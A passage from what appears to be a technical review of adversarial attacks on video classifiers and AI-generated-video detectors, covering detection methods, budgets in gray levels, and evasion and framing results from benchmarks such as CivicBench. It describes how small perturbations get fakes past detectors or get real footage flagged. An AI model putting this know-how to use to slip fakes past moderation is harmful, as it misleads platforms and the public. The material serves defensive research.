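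The detector then uses an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. An unusual frame tends to end up alone after far fewer splits than a typical one, so the detector flags the frames that are isolated soonest. The user has to estimate in advance what share of frames are adversarial, because this estimate determines how many get flagged. The method also relies on unusual items being rare, but attacked images in the main dataset outnumbered clean ones five to one.

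Abhulimhen and colleagues report detection rates at only two of the five budgets and don't break down false alarms by budget. The gray levels in the table are correct only if ε applies to pixels on a 0 to 1 scale. The last column shows the estimated increase in variance when FGSM is applied to a picture whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 50, assuming the noise is uncorrelated with the picture.

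| ε | Gray levels | Paper's description of the noise | Detected | False alarms | Added variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | Subtle | 94.3% | Not reported | 0.3% |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | Slightly more visible | Not reported | Not reported | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | Visible | Not reported | Not reported | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | Clearly visible | Not reported | Not reported | 26% |
| 0.2 | 51 | Not illustrated | 99.8% | Not reported | 104% |

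Detection generally rose with ε, as expected from the variance calculation. The 94.3% detection rate at the smallest budget is harder to explain, because an ordinary change between frames, such as a person walking into view, could easily alter the variance by more than 0.3%. The detector may use other features that the paper doesn't describe, or it may compare each frame with its original.

Overall recall is 97.5%, precision is 98.2% and accuracy is 98.7%. On the full dataset, that recall and precision would give a false-alarm rate of 8.9% and an accuracy of only 96.4%. All three overall figures would fit a test set with about 30% attacked images, where the false-alarm rate would be 0.8%.

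The clearest false-alarm figure comes from a 20-second video sampled at 10 frames per second. The detector flagged all 77 attacked frames, but also 13 of the 122 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 10.7%. The paper lists this rate as zero because its formulas treat the clean frames as the ones to detect. It doesn't state which ε the attack on this video used.

These results suggest that software can spot FGSM frames at a small budget, but don't establish how well the method would protect a video classifier. Abhulimhen and colleagues leave video-specific, iterative and black-box attacks to future work.

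### Testing many frames together

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of images, taken as a whole, differs from a clean reference set. The method requires access to the classifier's internal features and a representative set of clean images, but no knowledge of the attack. It flags the batch but doesn't identify which images are adversarial.

USAD runs the clean set and the batch through the classifier, records the features from the layer just before the final scores, and compares them in two ways. The first, variance discrepancy, is the squared difference between the feature spreads of the two sets. A set's spread, V, is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of its images. If that similarity is 0.70 in the clean set and 0.55 in the batch, the spreads are 0.30 and 0.45, and the discrepancy is 0.0225.

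Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures how the features respond to noise. USAD adds slightly different random noise to 200 copies of each image and records how the features vary across the copies. Adversarial images often lie close to a decision boundary, so their features may be less stable under noise than those of clean images.

USAD combines the two measures into one score, then uses a permutation test to decide whether the score is unusually high. It shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates the score after each shuffle. If the original score exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, USAD labels the batch adversarial. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% if the clean images in both sets are independent draws from the same source.

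To test USAD on video, Zhou and colleagues used 65 UCF-101 videos from two classes, archery and applying eye makeup. They attacked the videos with the 2018 method that minimizes the L2,1 norm, then compared 40 frames from each attacked video with clean frames of the same class. USAD detected 53 of the 65 attacks (81.5%) with no false alarms.

The result is promising, but the test was small and its conditions were favorable. With 65 videos, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 70% to 89%. If the researchers ran one clean test per video, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.5%. A deployed detector also couldn't reliably choose which class of clean frames to use for comparison, since the classifier's label may be wrong. Neighboring frames resemble each other, so they aren't the independent samples that the 5% guarantee requires.

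Zhou and colleagues don't state ε for the video test, but they vary it for still images. The table gives USAD's detection rates for FGSM, with batches of 50 attacked images. CIFAR-10 is a set of small labeled photographs, and ViT-B-16 is a transformer.

| Classifier and dataset | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.0% | 84.2% | 85.8% | 98.7% | 100% |
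| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 13.5% | 31.2% | 62.0% | 96.6% | 100% |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Detection rates at a budget of one gray level ranged from just above the 5% false-alarm rate to 100%, depending on the classifier and dataset. A larger budget didn't make attacks easier for every part of the detector to catch. On ViT-B-16, variance discrepancy alone detected 81.1% of FGSM batches at 3/255 but only 64.3% at 8/255.

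### Why evidence builds up over many frames

Suppose a detector gives each frame a suspicion score. Clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises a frame's mean score by d. If d is small, a single score is weak evidence of an attack. But if the detector averages n independent scores, the standard deviation falls to 1/√n, while an attack on every frame still shifts the mean by d. Attacked and clean clips are therefore d√n standard deviations apart.

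If the attack alters only k of the n frames, the average shifts by dk/n and the separation falls to dk/√n. For illustration, suppose that a change of 4 gray levels gives d = 0.5 and that d is proportional to the size of the change. A detector that averages over 32 frames and allows 1% false alarms per clip would then perform as follows:

| Frames altered | Change | Separation | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
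| 32 of 32 | 4 gray levels | 2.83 | 69% |
| 32 of 32 | 1 gray level | 0.71 | 5% |
| 1 of 32 | 4 gray levels | 0.09 | 1.3% |

When only one frame is altered, the detector's detection rate is barely higher than its false-alarm rate. A change of one gray level in every frame leaves more evidence, but still not much. Real frames would add less evidence than this calculation assumes because their scores are correlated.

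Zhou and colleagues found the same effect when they mixed attacked images with clean ones. They used USAD to compare batches of CIFAR-10 images with 100 clean references, and generated the attacked images with PGD at 8/255.

| Share of batch attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

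With one attacked image in a batch of 50, USAD raised an alarm 5% of the time, which is no higher than its permitted false-alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues calculate that halving the attacked share requires about four times the effective sample size, which is nm/(n + m) for n reference images and a batch of m. With 100 reference images, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100 however large the batch, which is why detection improved so little between batches of 200 and 1,000 images.

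Jia and colleagues' exception index has a similar weakness. If an attack changes the label of one frame in an otherwise steady 32-frame clip, α is at most about 0.03, far below the threshold of 0.175. Flagging the clip would take at least six exceptions.

Averaging across frames dilutes the evidence of an attack, so a detector can use the most suspicious frame instead. But then any of the 32 frames in a clean clip can trigger a false alarm.

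### People and software notice different things

Software can detect perturbations that people in a user study don't notice. Most participants in Redgrave and Czajka's survey missed perturbations of one gray level, while USAD detected every batch of FGSM images at that budget on ViT-B-16. The comparison favors the software, which had 50 attacked images and a clean reference set for each decision.

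Software can also use information that human vision discards or masks. PAT subtracts the background before looking for noise, and USAD examines the features that the attack disturbs inside the classifier. Viewers missed the one-frame attack during playback, but a detector can spend longer on each frame.

Software doesn't always detect perturbations reliably. PAT's network could hardly separate attacked frames from clean ones without the subtraction step, and USAD detected only 13.5% of FGSM batches on ResNet-50 when the perturbation budget was one gray level.

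Some changes may be easier for people to notice than for software to detect. Viewers easily noticed the flickering attack, but a detector that examines one frame at a time would register only a slight color cast. Pony and colleagues argue that sparse perturbations are easier for image-based detectors to detect, which is plausible but needs testing.

Whether a perturbation is "invisible" depends on who or what is looking for it. A claim that software can't detect an attack needs tests against detectors that report detection and false-alarm rates at each ε.

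### From frame alarms to useful alerts

A false-alarm rate that sounds low for one frame can be high for a clip. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean frames and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 32 frames is

1 − 0.99³² = 27.5%

If errors were independent across frames, keeping the false-alarm rate for a 32-frame clip at 1% would require a rate of about 0.03% per frame. At the isolation forest's rate of 10.7% per frame, about 97% of clean clips would contain a false alarm. Errors tend to occur together in similar frames, so the share of clips with a false alarm would probably be lower. If an error in one frame always meant an error in every frame of the clip, the false-alarm rate would be the same for clips as for frames.

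PAT's three-frame rule is one way to reduce false alarms. If each frame has a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, the chance of three or more false alarms in 32 frames is 0.4%. But the rule would make a one-frame attack very hard to catch. If the detector recognizes the altered frame 84% of the time, it would flag the clip about 88% of the time when one suspicious frame is enough, but 3% of the time when three are required.

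The usefulness of an alert also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that one clip in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of attacked clips with a false-alarm rate of 1% per clip. For every million clips:

| | Clips | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts (0.94%) are correct. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add five correct alerts. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%.

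The video tests described here are far too small to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. Researchers would need to test about 30,000 independent clean clips without a false alarm to show this with 95% confidence.

False alarms can also increase when ordinary footage changes. Zhou and colleagues tested the two parts of USAD on a second set of clean photographs similar to CIFAR-10, and the false-alarm rates rose to 7.8% and 9.8%, above the intended 5%. When they adjusted the thresholds to allow 1% false alarms on the new photographs, they still detected more than 99% of PGD batches at 4/255. A video platform would need to recalibrate in the same way for new cameras, compression settings or kinds of content.

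A detector with many false alarms can still serve as a first filter. The platform could run a slower check on flagged clips or send a small number of them to human reviewers. Jia and colleagues used their detector to choose between two methods of removing perturbations, which raised classification accuracy on a mix of clean and attacked videos from 26% to 48%. Applying the better of the two methods to every video gave 44%.

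### Detectors under adaptive attack

Most of the detection rates above come from attacks that did not account for the detector. Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker with access to AdvIT and reported that the detection rate stayed almost the same. They also found that perturbations designed around one optical-flow estimator rarely worked against another. This is stronger evidence than exists for the other early video detectors, which Jia and colleagues and Thakur and Li tested only against existing attacks on the classifier.

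Later results for still images are a reason to be cautious about such claims. Zhou and colleagues tested USAD and its two components against PGD and an adaptive version of PGD that is also optimized to evade detection. All attacks used a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Batch of 10, PGD | Batch of 10, adaptive | Batch of 50, PGD | Batch of 50, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
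| Covariance discrepancy | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
| USAD, both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

Variance discrepancy's detection rate fell from 100% against ordinary attacks to 18.6% against an informed attacker on small batches, so a high rate against ordinary attacks can be a poor guide to performance against an informed attacker. Combining the two measures considerably improved detection, as did using larger batches.

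A different adaptive attack was more effective, reducing USAD's detection rate to 44.8% with batches of 50. It also completely evaded PFD, a 2025 detector that checks images one at a time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that USAD is substantially more robust than PFD against this attack, but USAD still missed more than half of the attacked batches, which is a serious weakness.

These experiments didn't include AdvIT, so they don't disprove its 2019 result, but that result depends on how strong the adaptive attack was. USAD's video test doesn't settle the question either, because it used a 2018 attack that wasn't designed to avoid detection. A current test of AdvIT would need several independently designed adaptive attacks on modern video classifiers, at a fixed false-alarm rate.

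## Detectors of fake video under attack

Most fake-video detectors, unlike adversarial-example detectors, cannot recognize a perturbation, so an attacker can add one to a clip to make them mislabel it.

### From a score to a decision

A fake-video detector scores each clip on how closely it resembles AI-generated footage and flags clips that score at least a threshold τ. Developers set τ by scoring a collection of real clips and choosing a value that only a small share of them reach. With 1,000 real clips and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, τ is the 50th-highest score. The detection rate is the share of generated clips that score at least τ.

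A threshold set on one kind of footage may give a different false-alarm rate on another. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) ran five published detectors on real political footage at thresholds meant to flag 5% of real clips. The detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1%.

Detectors' default settings vary even more. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them fake, after simulating the compression that reposting causes. At default settings, one detector flagged every video, while another flagged only 0.5% of the real videos but missed 88% of the fakes. Even without an adversarial attack, the best detector caught only 14.1% of the fakes when each threshold was set to flag 1% of real videos.

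An attacker may attempt evasion, altering a fake so that its score falls below τ and it passes as real, or framing, altering real footage so that its score rises to τ and the detector flags it as fake. Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020) described both goals early on in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, and noted that framing could help someone cover up a real event.

Raising the threshold for flagging a video as fake makes it harder to get a real clip flagged (framing) but easier to get a fake past the detector (evasion). Suppose a fake scores 0.80, a real clip scores 0.30, and an attack can move either score by 0.40. At a threshold of 0.50, both attacks succeed. At 0.75, framing fails because the real clip only reaches 0.70, but evasion only has to lower the fake's score by a little more than 0.05. Testing only one attack can therefore make a detector look better than it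 is, since a detector that never flagged anything would pass every framing test.

### Early attacks on faces

Gandhi and Jain (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, attacked two detectors of fake celebrity faces in still images. They chose ε = 0.02 for FGSM after weighing the attack's success against visible distortion at several values between 0.01 and 0.10. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so the chosen budget is about 5 gray levels on a 255-level scale, and the values tested span 2.6 to 25.5. White-box FGSM reduced the share of fakes recognized from 99.7% to zero on one network and from about 95% to 7.5% on the other. With perturbations transferred from the other network, the first still recognized 8.9% of fakes and the second 20.8%.

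Gandhi and Jain chose ε as a compromise, without measuring the threshold of visibility. In a later study by Redgrave and Czajka, most participants noticed perturbations of 4 gray levels, slightly less than this budget. Gandhi and Jain tested only evasion.

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, extended the attacks to video, including compressed video. Their iterative attack fooled one detector of fake faces on 99.85% of uncompressed frames, and the largest change to any pixel in a frame averaged about 1 gray level. A version designed to survive compression succeeded on 98.23% of compressed frames, with an average largest change of 3.3 gray levels. On uncompressed video, the first attack also fooled a detector that examined seven frames at once every time, but it needed larger changes, averaging 9.4 gray levels.

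Neekhara and colleagues altered 100 fake videos so that detectors would label them real, and 100 real videos so that detectors would label them fake. Their white-box attack always succeeded. Perturbations made for one detector fooled the others on 12% to 94% of videos, and on 33.5% to 99% after the researchers allowed for differences in how the detectors crop and resize faces. They report success rates only for the two goals combined, so it isn't clear which was easier.

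### CivicBench

Cakiroglu and colleagues published CivicBench in November 2026 to measure evasion and framing separately on political video. It contains 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians, made by running 1,350 prompts through each of eight openly available video generators. Another 2,632 clips show real speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. Detectors receive 11 frames from each clip.

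The researchers trained most of the detectors on a general collection of generated and real video, then tested them on CivicBench without retraining. For the attack tests, they reset each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of CivicBench's real clips as fake. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector. Most detectors faced two iterative gradient attacks and one attack that needs only the detector's scores, and for each clip the researchers used the result of the attack that succeeded with the smallest budget. An attack counted only if it still worked after the clip was saved with 8-bit pixel values, so the success rates exclude attacks that rounding would undo.

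Six of the published detectors had no special protection against attacks. They include a simple classifier built on CLIP (an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions) and two detectors that read the motion data in a compressed video file, STREAM-MV and MV-MobileNet. Two other designs aim to resist attacks. Mavali and colleagues' detector uses a version of CLIP trained on attacked images, and CivicBench tests it with three such encoders (R2, R4 and Δ-CLIP). Shahjahan and colleagues' detector combines CLIP with a measure of image noise. The last row is Tau-Anchor, the defense that Cakiroglu and colleagues propose. Budgets are in gray levels.

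| Detector | Fakes flagged, no attack | Evasion, ε = 1 | Evasion, ε = 2 | Evasion, ε = 4 | Real clips flagged, ε = 1 | Real clips flagged, ε = 2 | Real clips flagged, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP classifier | 36.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ReStraV | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| D3 | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| STREAM | 30.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
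| STREAM-MV | 11.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| MV-MobileNet | 8.6% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 56.5% |
| Mavali, R2 | 38.1% | 23.6% | 16.4% | 13.5% | 26.1% | 53.6% | 88.4% |
| Mavali, R4 | 39.4% | 33.9% | 28.9% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 30.4% | 62.3% |
| Mavali, Δ-CLIP | 18.2% | 13.5% | 13.0% | 9.9% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 10.1% |
| Shahjahan | 23.3% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 91.3% | 97.1% | 98.6% |
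| Tau-Anchor | 77.9% | 73.1% | 66.8% | 58.5% | 12.4% | 14.1% | 22.2% |

The six unprotected detectors missed most of the generated clips even without an attack. After changes of one gray level, they flagged at most 4.5%. ReStraV had flagged only 0.9% before the attack, so there were almost no detections to prevent. The CLIP classifier and STREAM are better evidence of what the attack can do, because each flagged about a third of the fakes before it and none after.

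The framing results don't have this problem, since every detector started with a low false-alarm rate. A change of one gray level made four of the six unprotected detectors flag all or nearly all of the attacked real clips as fake. Each of these detectors was tested on only 69 real clips, but a result of 100% still makes a true rate below about 96% unlikely.

Detectors that resisted one attack didn't always resist the other. With the R2 encoder, Mavali and colleagues' detector kept more than a third of its detections under evasion at 4 gray levels, but framing at that budget made it flag 88.4% of real clips as fake. With Δ-CLIP, the detector was the hardest to frame, partly because its 5% threshold was so strict that it caught only 18.2% of fakes. At its original training threshold, it flagged 35.1% of unattacked real clips.

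Keeping a detector's parameters secret may not protect it. In one example, the score-only attack made STREAM classify a fake as real with a budget of one gray level. The attack could make up to 1,000 queries per clip, a number that a service could restrict. Most of the successful evasions still worked after the re-encoding that an ordinary upload involves, including 74% of those against STREAM.

### Why one gray level can be enough

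Cakiroglu and colleagues explain these results by comparing two distances. A clip's *margin* is how far its score lies on the correct side of the threshold, and an attack's *reach* is the farthest it can move that score within the budget. A fake stays flagged if its margin is at least as large as the reach.

On detectors that use Δ-CLIP, reach grew almost in proportion to the budget. Dividing a clip's margin by its reach at one gray level therefore estimates the budget at which its label changes, much as the distance formula does for a linear classifier. Predictions made from attacks at one gray level came within 11 percentage points of the measured share of labels that changed at four gray levels.

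For fakes that STREAM flagged, the median estimate was 0.08 gray levels. The smallest change an attacker can make to an 8-bit value is one gray level, which moves a typical score about 12 times as far as necessary. For detectors built on Δ-CLIP, the median was between 5.3 and 8.4 gray levels. The encoder therefore affects robustness far more than a small adjustment to the threshold could.

Small perturbations can also change motion data. A codec describes each block of a frame by pointing to the most similar block in the previous frame, and the second-best match is often almost as similar. The median gap between their matching errors was 0.15 to 0.34 gray levels per pixel. If each pixel in both frames can change by up to ε, each candidate's matching error can change by up to 2ε, so the gap between two candidates can change by up to 4ε. With ε set to one gray level, only 5% to 11% of blocks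 had a large enough gap to guarantee that their motion data would stay the same.

Detectors that use this data can look robust because gradients don't pass through the codec. Cakiroglu and colleagues instead searched for perturbations by running the codec. They treat the number of fakes that each of these two detectors still flagged as an upper bound, so a better search might hide more.

### The proposed defense

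Tau-Anchor starts from Δ-CLIP, averages its features over the 11 frames, and scores the result with a linear formula. Further training includes attacks meant to make generated clips look real and real clips look generated. An extra loss term pushes the scores of attacked fakes further above an estimate of the threshold that the detector will use in practice.

At a budget of 2 gray levels, Tau-Anchor still flagged 66.8% of fakes, compared with at most 28.9% for the other detectors. It missed about 22% of fakes without any attack, and the attack hid another 11%. Framing at the same budget raised its false-alarm rate from 8% to 14%. The starting rate was above 5% because the attacked sample overrepresented legislature clips, which Tau-Anchor wrongly flags most often.

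Most of the improvement came from training on attacked clips rather than from the term tied to the threshold. Without further training, a simple classifier on the same encoder caught only 18.2% of unattacked fakes. With Mądry and colleagues' standard adversarial training, the detector performed about as well as Tau-Anchor at 1 and 2 gray levels. The threshold term helped mainly at 4 gray levels, where removing it reduced detection from 59.3% to 54.6% on a smaller set of clips.

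Tau-Anchor's accuracy also depends on its training data. When trained on older generators, it caught only 29.9% of unattacked CivicBench fakes. Even with the better training set, its detection rate under attack at 2 gray levels ranged from 40.1% for one generator's clips to 99.6% for another's.

### CAM-VFD's much higher detection rates

*CAM-VFD*, published in May 2026, reports a far smaller loss of accuracy under attack. Its detector combines three pretrained encoders, for appearance, motion and depth, and looks for contradictions between them. The attack tests used clips from one generator, CogVideo, in the GenVidBench benchmark. The tests appear to include only generated clips, so accuracy would be the share of fakes that the detector still flags.

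| Attack on the full model | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.22% | 88.94% | 82.31% |
| PGD, 20 steps | not reported | 85.42% | 77.68% |

The detector's accuracy was 99.74% without an attack. Under attack, it recognized more than three-quarters of fakes at eight times the perturbation budget that defeated most of CivicBench's unprotected detectors.

Different data can't explain this contrast, because Cakiroglu and colleagues also attacked detectors on GenVidBench:

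| Detector | Trained on attacked images or video | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP classifier | No | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| STREAM | No | 97.9% | 0% | 0% |
| MV-MobileNet | No | 95.6% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Mavali, R4 | Yes | 94.9% | 85.2% | 66.3% |
| Mavali, Δ-CLIP | Yes | 94.3% | 93.3% | 86.5% |
| Tau-Anchor | Yes | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The CLIP classifier was almost perfect on this benchmark before the attack but useless at 2 gray levels. CAM-VFD also uses CLIP for appearance, and the paper describes no training on attacked videos. Yet CAM-VFD scored 85.42% under PGD at 4 gray levels, close to the result for Mavali and colleagues' detector on Δ-CLIP, an encoder trained to resist such attacks. The two studies used different generators from the benchmark, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference between CAM-VFD and the CLIP classifier.

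The decision threshold doesn't explain it either. CAM-VFD uses a fixed cutoff of 0.5, whereas Cakiroglu and colleagues set each threshold to allow 5% false alarms. In its main test, CAM-VFD correctly classified 99.52% of real videos, a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. If the attacked version had a similar rate, changing its cutoff to allow 5% false alarms would make it flag more fakes.

The attacks in CivicBench were stronger, with 100 steps for PGD instead of 20, but the number of steps is probably not the main reason. For PGD, 20 steps are usually enough to defeat an unprotected network at 8/255. Against CAM-VFD, PGD reduced accuracy by only 3.5 to 4.6 points more than FGSM. Such a small advantage can mean that the detector is robust, or that the attack used a poor step size or misleading gradients. *CAM-VFD* doesn't report the step size, and Kinfu and Vidal found that a badly chosen one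 can make PGD very weak on video.

Problems with the gradients are the most plausible explanation. CAM-VFD resizes and normalizes frames separately for its encoders, and some common software for this breaks the chain of calculations that backpropagation needs, so an attack would miss part of the gradient. Very confident predictions can also make the attack fail. If the software rounds the probability of the correct label to exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can become zero, and FGSM then leaves the video unchanged. The paper doesn't give enough detail to show whether either problem occurred.

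It is also unclear whether an uploader could make the changes used in the attacks. The paper tests an attack on appearance alone and attributes its limited effect to the motion and depth encoders being unaffected. They would be unaffected only if the perturbation were added to the appearance encoder's input alone. Someone who uploads a video can't do this, because all three encoders use the same pixels. The attack on the full model perturbs all three inputs, but the paper doesn't specify whether they share one perturbation.

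MV-MobileNet's results on GenVidBench show why access to gradients matters. It was the only unprotected detector in that comparison to keep a high detection rate, and it reads codec data that gradients can't reach. The best check on CAM-VFD would be an attack that uses only its scores, along with a stronger gradient attack on one shared set of pixels. This test would be practical because CivicBench's public software can run its attacks on any detector that turns frames into a score. Until someone runs it, CAM-VFD's figures are better read as results against particular attacks than as evidence that the detector is robust. The figures also don't cover framing.

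### A budget outside pixel space

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, report another ε that is easy to misinterpret. Their training method, FORGE, is meant to help detectors recognize fakes from unfamiliar generators. In one test, they attacked the detector with ε = 0.01. This attack didn't change pixels, so its ε shouldn't be read as the roughly 2.6 gray levels it would represent on a 0 to 1 pixel scale.

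It changed token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a transformer uses to represent patches of a frame. Unlike pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, these numbers have no fixed range, and their scale depends on the network. The same pixel change can move one embedding by much more than 0.01 and another by much less. Some changes to the embeddings may not correspond to any video, and an uploader can only influence the embeddings by changing pixels.

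Even within FORGE, two values of ε may be measured differently. In training, ε = 0.3 sets the L2 norm of the change to each selected token. If the test's ε = 0.01 caps the change to each number, as is usual for FGSM, a token with 768 numbers could change by an L2 norm of up to 0.01 × √768, or about 0.28. Although 0.3 is thirty times 0.01, the two budgets would then be nearly equal.

The test does allow a comparison between detectors attacked in the same way. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. Under PGD, FORGE scored 0.501, compared with 0.249 for a CLIP detector and 0.182 for UNITE, another published detector. With no false alarms, FORGE's score would mean that it still caught about a third of the fakes. These scores should not be plotted on a graph of detection against gray levels.

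### Why human review is a weak backstop

There is little evidence that a platform's human reviewers would notice a one-gray-level attack that fools its software, since most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants missed such perturbations even in still images they could study. Reviewers may have a better chance at 4 gray levels, where the successful CivicBench attacks had a median PSNR of 37.2 dB, which implies a typical change of about 3.5 gray levels. But an attacker who can succeed at one gray level has no reason to use a larger budget.

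If human reviewers see only the clips that the detector flags, a fake that evades the detector never reaches them. Sending them a random sample of unflagged clips would help only if they could recognize the fakes by other signs, such as impossible movement or distorted objects.

People also struggle to tell real videos from AI-generated ones. Liu and colleagues asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to label 22 clips from their benchmark as real or AI-generated. The participants were right 54.7% of the time, about what they would have scored by calling every clip fake. They recognized 44.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about a third of the real clips, and the specialists did no better than the students. The set of clips was small, and the researchers had removed some clues that viewers might use. The clips had no adversarial perturbations, so the poor results reflect how hard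 the fakes themselves were to recognize.

In a framing attack, reviewers see real footage flagged as fake, with nothing visible to explain the warning. They may uphold the mistake if they trust the detector. If they judge by the picture instead, they may overrule it, but they would then tend to approve convincing fakes too.

Evidence from outside the clip can help when the pixels alone don't reveal an attack. If the person who filmed an event supplies the original file, reviewers can subtract it from the flagged copy to find changes as small as one gray level, although ordinary compression also leaves differences. They can also run the detector on the original or look for other recordings of the same event. A fake made entirely by AI may have no original footage or other recordings to check, and its creator can keep the unperturbed version private.
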